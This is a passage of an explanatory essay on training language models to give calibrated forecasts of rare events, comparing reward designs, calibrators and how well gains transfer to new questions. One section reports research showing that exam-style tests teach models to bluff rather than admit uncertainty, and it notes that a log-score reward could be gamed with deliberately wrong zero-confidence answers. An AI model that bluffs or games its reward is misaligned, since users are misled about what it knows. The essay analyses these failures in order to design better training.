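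Training also improved how the model responded to new evidence. Before training, the model shifted its probabilities about eight times too far, measured in log odds. Afterwards, one version shifted them by close to the right amount. This is encouraging because models in the FreeCiv simulation also overreacted to news, but nobody has tested whether the improvement would carry over to such a different task.

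### Less noisy targets

A model could learn more from each question if its reward depended on a probability instead of a single yes-or-no outcome. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) tried this with American football in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*. Suppose a team leads by three points with five minutes left, and teams in similar positions have won 70% of the time. Their method rewards a forecast for being close to 70%, whether or not this team goes on to win.

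Rewarding the result of the individual game failed, partly because it damaged the model's written reasoning. Xu and colleagues suggest that such rewards may teach a model to justify the outcome it happened to see. Singh and colleagues therefore also prevented the reward from changing the reasoning. When it answered directly, their 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market, but a simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score.

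A model can be rewarded for matching how often similar events happened, rather than for predicting each outcome. If similar events happened 1% of the time, an answer of 1% always earns the highest reward, whereas rewards based on single outcomes would favour an answer of 0% in 99 cases out of 100. But someone has to decide which events are similar, so the model learns from that person's choice of reference class. That choice is easier in football, which has thousands of comparable positions, than for a first-ever treaty, which has no obvious set of comparable cases.

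Human forecasts are another source of information about probabilities. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built a small *calibrator*, a 1-billion-parameter model that takes a question and another model's forecast and corrects the forecast. It outputs a mixture of five Beta distributions, and the mixture's mean is the new forecast.

A yes-or-no outcome can't show how wide such a distribution should be. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have an average of 60%, so they get the same log score whatever happens, although Beta(3, 2) represents much weaker evidence. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of forecasts on Metaculus and the movement of prices on Polymarket. Its wider distributions tended to accompany larger errors, so their width was a useful warning.

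On 1,614 later questions, the calibrator lowered Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, and slightly improved its discrimination. A version trained only on outcomes did nearly as well, with a calibration error of 0.036 and a Brier score of 0.128, so the human forecasts accounted for only a small part of the gain. The human crowd had a Brier score of 0.061.

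Crowds and markets could also mislead a model about first-ever events. A model trained on the betting before the 2025 conclave would have learned to give Prevost a 1% or 2% chance of becoming pope, and Silver argued that those bettors knew very little about the church. Xu and colleagues describe market prices as a trade-off, since they provide many more training targets than final outcomes do but contain the participants' mistakes.

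### Tests that reward guessing

Some training encourages models to guess rather than express uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or a blank. A student who doesn't know someone's birthday should still guess, because a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point is better than no chance. Under the same scoring, a model that admits ignorance will on average score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

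Most of the main tests of language models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and developers try to improve their models' scores on them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that models learn to guess as a result. They want to change the scoring of existing tests, because a few extra tests of honesty would have little influence beside the many that reward bluffing. For example, if a test gave one point for a correct answer, deducted three for a mistake, and gave zero for "I don't know", a model would gain from guessing only when it was more than 75% sure.

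*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect in a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, with some of the necessary passages missing. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, the model's calibration error on other subjects rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after. This supports the argument about guessing, although it is a modest change in one small model.

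They then added the Brier score to the reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the new reward is

c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore earns the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. On new questions of the same kind, the model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy was similar, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

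The log score wouldn't work in this formula. A model that honestly gave an answer a 50% chance would expect 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while one that deliberately gave a wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. A yes/no forecaster can't exploit this, because the question fixes the event. That is why the log score is safe for training on supply disruptions but not for training on quizzes. (Later work has built on the version with the Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.)

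In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a similar reward for forecasts in which the model has to name the outcome, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. They trained a model called OpenForecaster on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They object to yes/no questions because bad reasoning has a good chance of producing the right answer by luck. This problem is much worse for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, any argument for "no" will produce the right answer 99% of the time.

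Rewarding only accuracy harmed the model's calibration. Rewarding only the researchers' version of the Brier score, which is equivalent to the formula by Damani and colleagues, made the model explore too little on hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right receives an average reward of only 0.0025 under that score, so the model gains little by finding it. The researchers therefore added a reward for accuracy. Practice at thinking of possible answers might help with outcomes nobody has listed, though a question whose one correct answer is a name in yesterday's newspaper is still fairly narrow.

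The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at factual questions that a model did not answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In autumn 2026, the firm found large differences among leading models, so frequent guessing doesn't seem to be unavoidable in strong models.

A low rate of guessing doesn't show that a model is good at judging what it knows, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. A low rate is also only weak evidence about forecasts, where the user needs a probability even if the model is very unsure.

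### Whether the gains carry over

Several studies tested trained models on questions from new sources, with mixed results:

| Training | New questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues' quiz reward | Six other sets of quiz questions | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Metaculus | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.159 |
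| OpenForecaster | Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| Dai and colleagues' calibrator, applied to Qwen3-32B | Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.059 |

The quiz model improved on unfamiliar subjects, but its error there remained seven times as large as on familiar ones. It could still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, possibly because signs of uncertainty, such as failing to find the necessary fact in a passage, are similar across subjects.

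The two *Future-as-Label* rows show the same trained model. Its calibration improved on Metaculus but got worse on Kalshi, where Dai and colleagues tested it on 3,208 questions. Its Brier score on Kalshi was 0.258, worse than the untrained model's 0.238 and worse than always answering 50%. Kalshi's questions aren't even very unfamiliar, since they are ordinary yes/no questions from another betting site.

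One explanation is that the model learned a correction in training that suited only some collections of questions. Dai and colleagues also tested two standard formulas that simply rescale forecasts. After being fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket questions, both made calibration on Kalshi worse, with errors of 0.148 and 0.141. If most questions on one site end in "no", a model can improve its score there by lowering its forecasts, but lowering them will hurt its score where "yes" is more common. The calibrator may have avoided this problem because it also reads the question.

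Igoe and colleagues ran a stricter test, training their model on two of their three areas of biology and testing it on the third. The model's probabilities were still about the right size (calibration), but they did not separate the more likely hypotheses from the less likely ones (discrimination). Depending on the area tested, the model kept between 26% and 70% of the Brier score performance of a model trained on all three.

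Even the successful part of that result is doubtful, because the researchers had balanced each field so that exactly half of its hypotheses were true. A model that had learned only to keep its forecasts around 50% would therefore look well calibrated in all three fields. The researchers acknowledge that this balance may explain the transfer. For first-ever events, where the true rates may range from far below 1% to above 50%, the same habit would make many forecasts badly wrong.

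### Training in simulated worlds

Simulated worlds like those of Lee and colleagues could provide better training data. Training could reward the forecast closest to an event's frequency in 1,000 replays. If the event's true probability were 1%, a forecast of 0% would then beat a forecast of 1% only about 3% of the time, compared with 99% of the time if forecasts were scored against a single outcome.

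Researchers could also simulate as many unusual disasters as they liked, including kinds that history has never recorded. But nobody seems to have tested whether such training improves forecasts of real events, and Xu and colleagues call the transfer from simulated worlds to real forecasting uncertain.

A model trained in a game might learn only how often the game's programmers made reactors melt down. Training only in the simulated city, where models overestimated rare disasters, might also teach a model to lower all its forecasts. That would make it worse at forecasting wars in FreeCiv, which models already underestimated. Training in many worlds with different rules and rates should reduce this risk, since no single correction would work in all of them.

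### No guarantee against a changed world

No training method can guarantee calibration if the world can change in any way. Suppose two possible futures share the same history up to today, but 1% of a large set of first-ever events happen in one and 20% happen in the other. A model trained on that history gives the same forecasts in both futures, so its average forecast must be at least 9.5 percentage points off in one of them. More data about the past can't lower that minimum error, because the past is the same in both cases.

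It is also impossible to prove that every individual forecast is right when cases never repeat exactly and the forecaster always gives the same answer to the same question. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) shows that no finite set of outcomes is enough to prove this, so no learning method can guarantee that every probability is correct. Any test has to group different questions and check the average.

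*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) treats forecasting as a repeated game. In each round, the forecaster states a probability, learns the outcome, and adjusts. The right adjustments guarantee that the average error approaches zero over time, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. For example, a forecaster who finds that events given a 2% chance are happening 10% of the time can begin to correct the mistake.

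This guarantee applies to the long run and allows large errors before then. A rain forecaster gets a result every day and can recover quickly from a change in the climate, but a forecaster of nuclear war gets hardly any useful feedback before the one result that matters. A language model also doesn't learn from outcomes after its training ends, unless someone retrains it or adds a system that corrects its forecasts. The guarantee therefore offers little help to someone who asks a chatbot about a first-ever event.

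Training could also target extremes directly. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* makes calibration on extreme values part of the training goal for weather forecasts, because an ordinary score gives those values too little influence. This can't protect against a change in how often extremes occur, since the model still learns from past weather.

### Whether methods can transfer

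Training may still be useful without this guarantee. Insurers and engineers can't rule out a future unlike the past either, yet their methods often work. The hope is that training teaches language models methods of estimation that remain useful when the facts change. Someone who has learned to look for comparable cases, count how often the event could have happened, and allow for missing outcomes can use these methods on a subject they have never studied.

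There is a little evidence that models learn such methods. In the supply-chain study by Turtel and colleagues, an automated evaluator judged the model's reasoning before and after training. The share of answers that started from a base rate rose from 9% to 50%, and the share that used an explicit forecasting model rose from 25% to 96%, although the prompt didn't include instructions to do either. But the researchers measured this on the subject the model had trained on, and the model might still use the base rate for supply disruptions when asked about wars. A model can also mention a base rate without using it well.

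The biology results suggest that a good forecasting method can't replace knowledge the model has no way of getting. A forecaster may know how to weigh evidence in general and still not know which experiments matter in genetics. On an unfamiliar subject, a good method might lead the model to search for the missing information, or at least to give less extreme probabilities.

An experiment could test this directly by holding out whole kinds of event:

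1. Sort tens of thousands of resolved questions by kind, such as coups, bankruptcies, volcanic eruptions and court rulings. The kinds should have very different base rates.
2. Train a model on most of the kinds, and remove any training question that gives away information about the others.
3. Test it on the remaining kinds, using events from after the end of its training data.
4. Repeat the process with different kinds held out, so that no single lucky choice determines the result.
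5. Compare the model with its untrained version, with a simple rescaling of the untrained version's forecasts, and with a constant forecast at the average rate of the training questions.

The test needs events whose base rates differ from the training rate. Suppose 20% of the events in the training questions happened, but only 1% of the coups and 80% of the company mergers in the test did. A model that had learned only the training rate would give forecasts near 20% for both. A model that had learned to estimate would give low probabilities to the coups and high ones to the mergers, and would also tend to give higher probabilities to the coups that happened than to those that didn't. Coups should be compared only with other coups, because otherwise a model could get credit for discrimination just by knowing that mergers are more common.

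Such an experiment is feasible for moderately rare events. With 2,000 questions about coups, a true rate of 1% would produce about 20 coups, while forecasts averaging 3% would imply 60. That difference is easy to detect if the coups are largely independent. For rates near one in 10,000, the researchers would need simulated worlds, and they could hold out whole simulations in the same way.

None of the studies described here ran the full experiment. Igoe and colleagues came closest by holding out a whole field, but all their fields had the same base rate. Dai and colleagues changed the source of the questions but did not hold out particular kinds of event. Even a successful experiment would cover only kinds of event that have happened often enough for someone to collect questions about them, so some doubt would remain about events that resemble nothing in the record.
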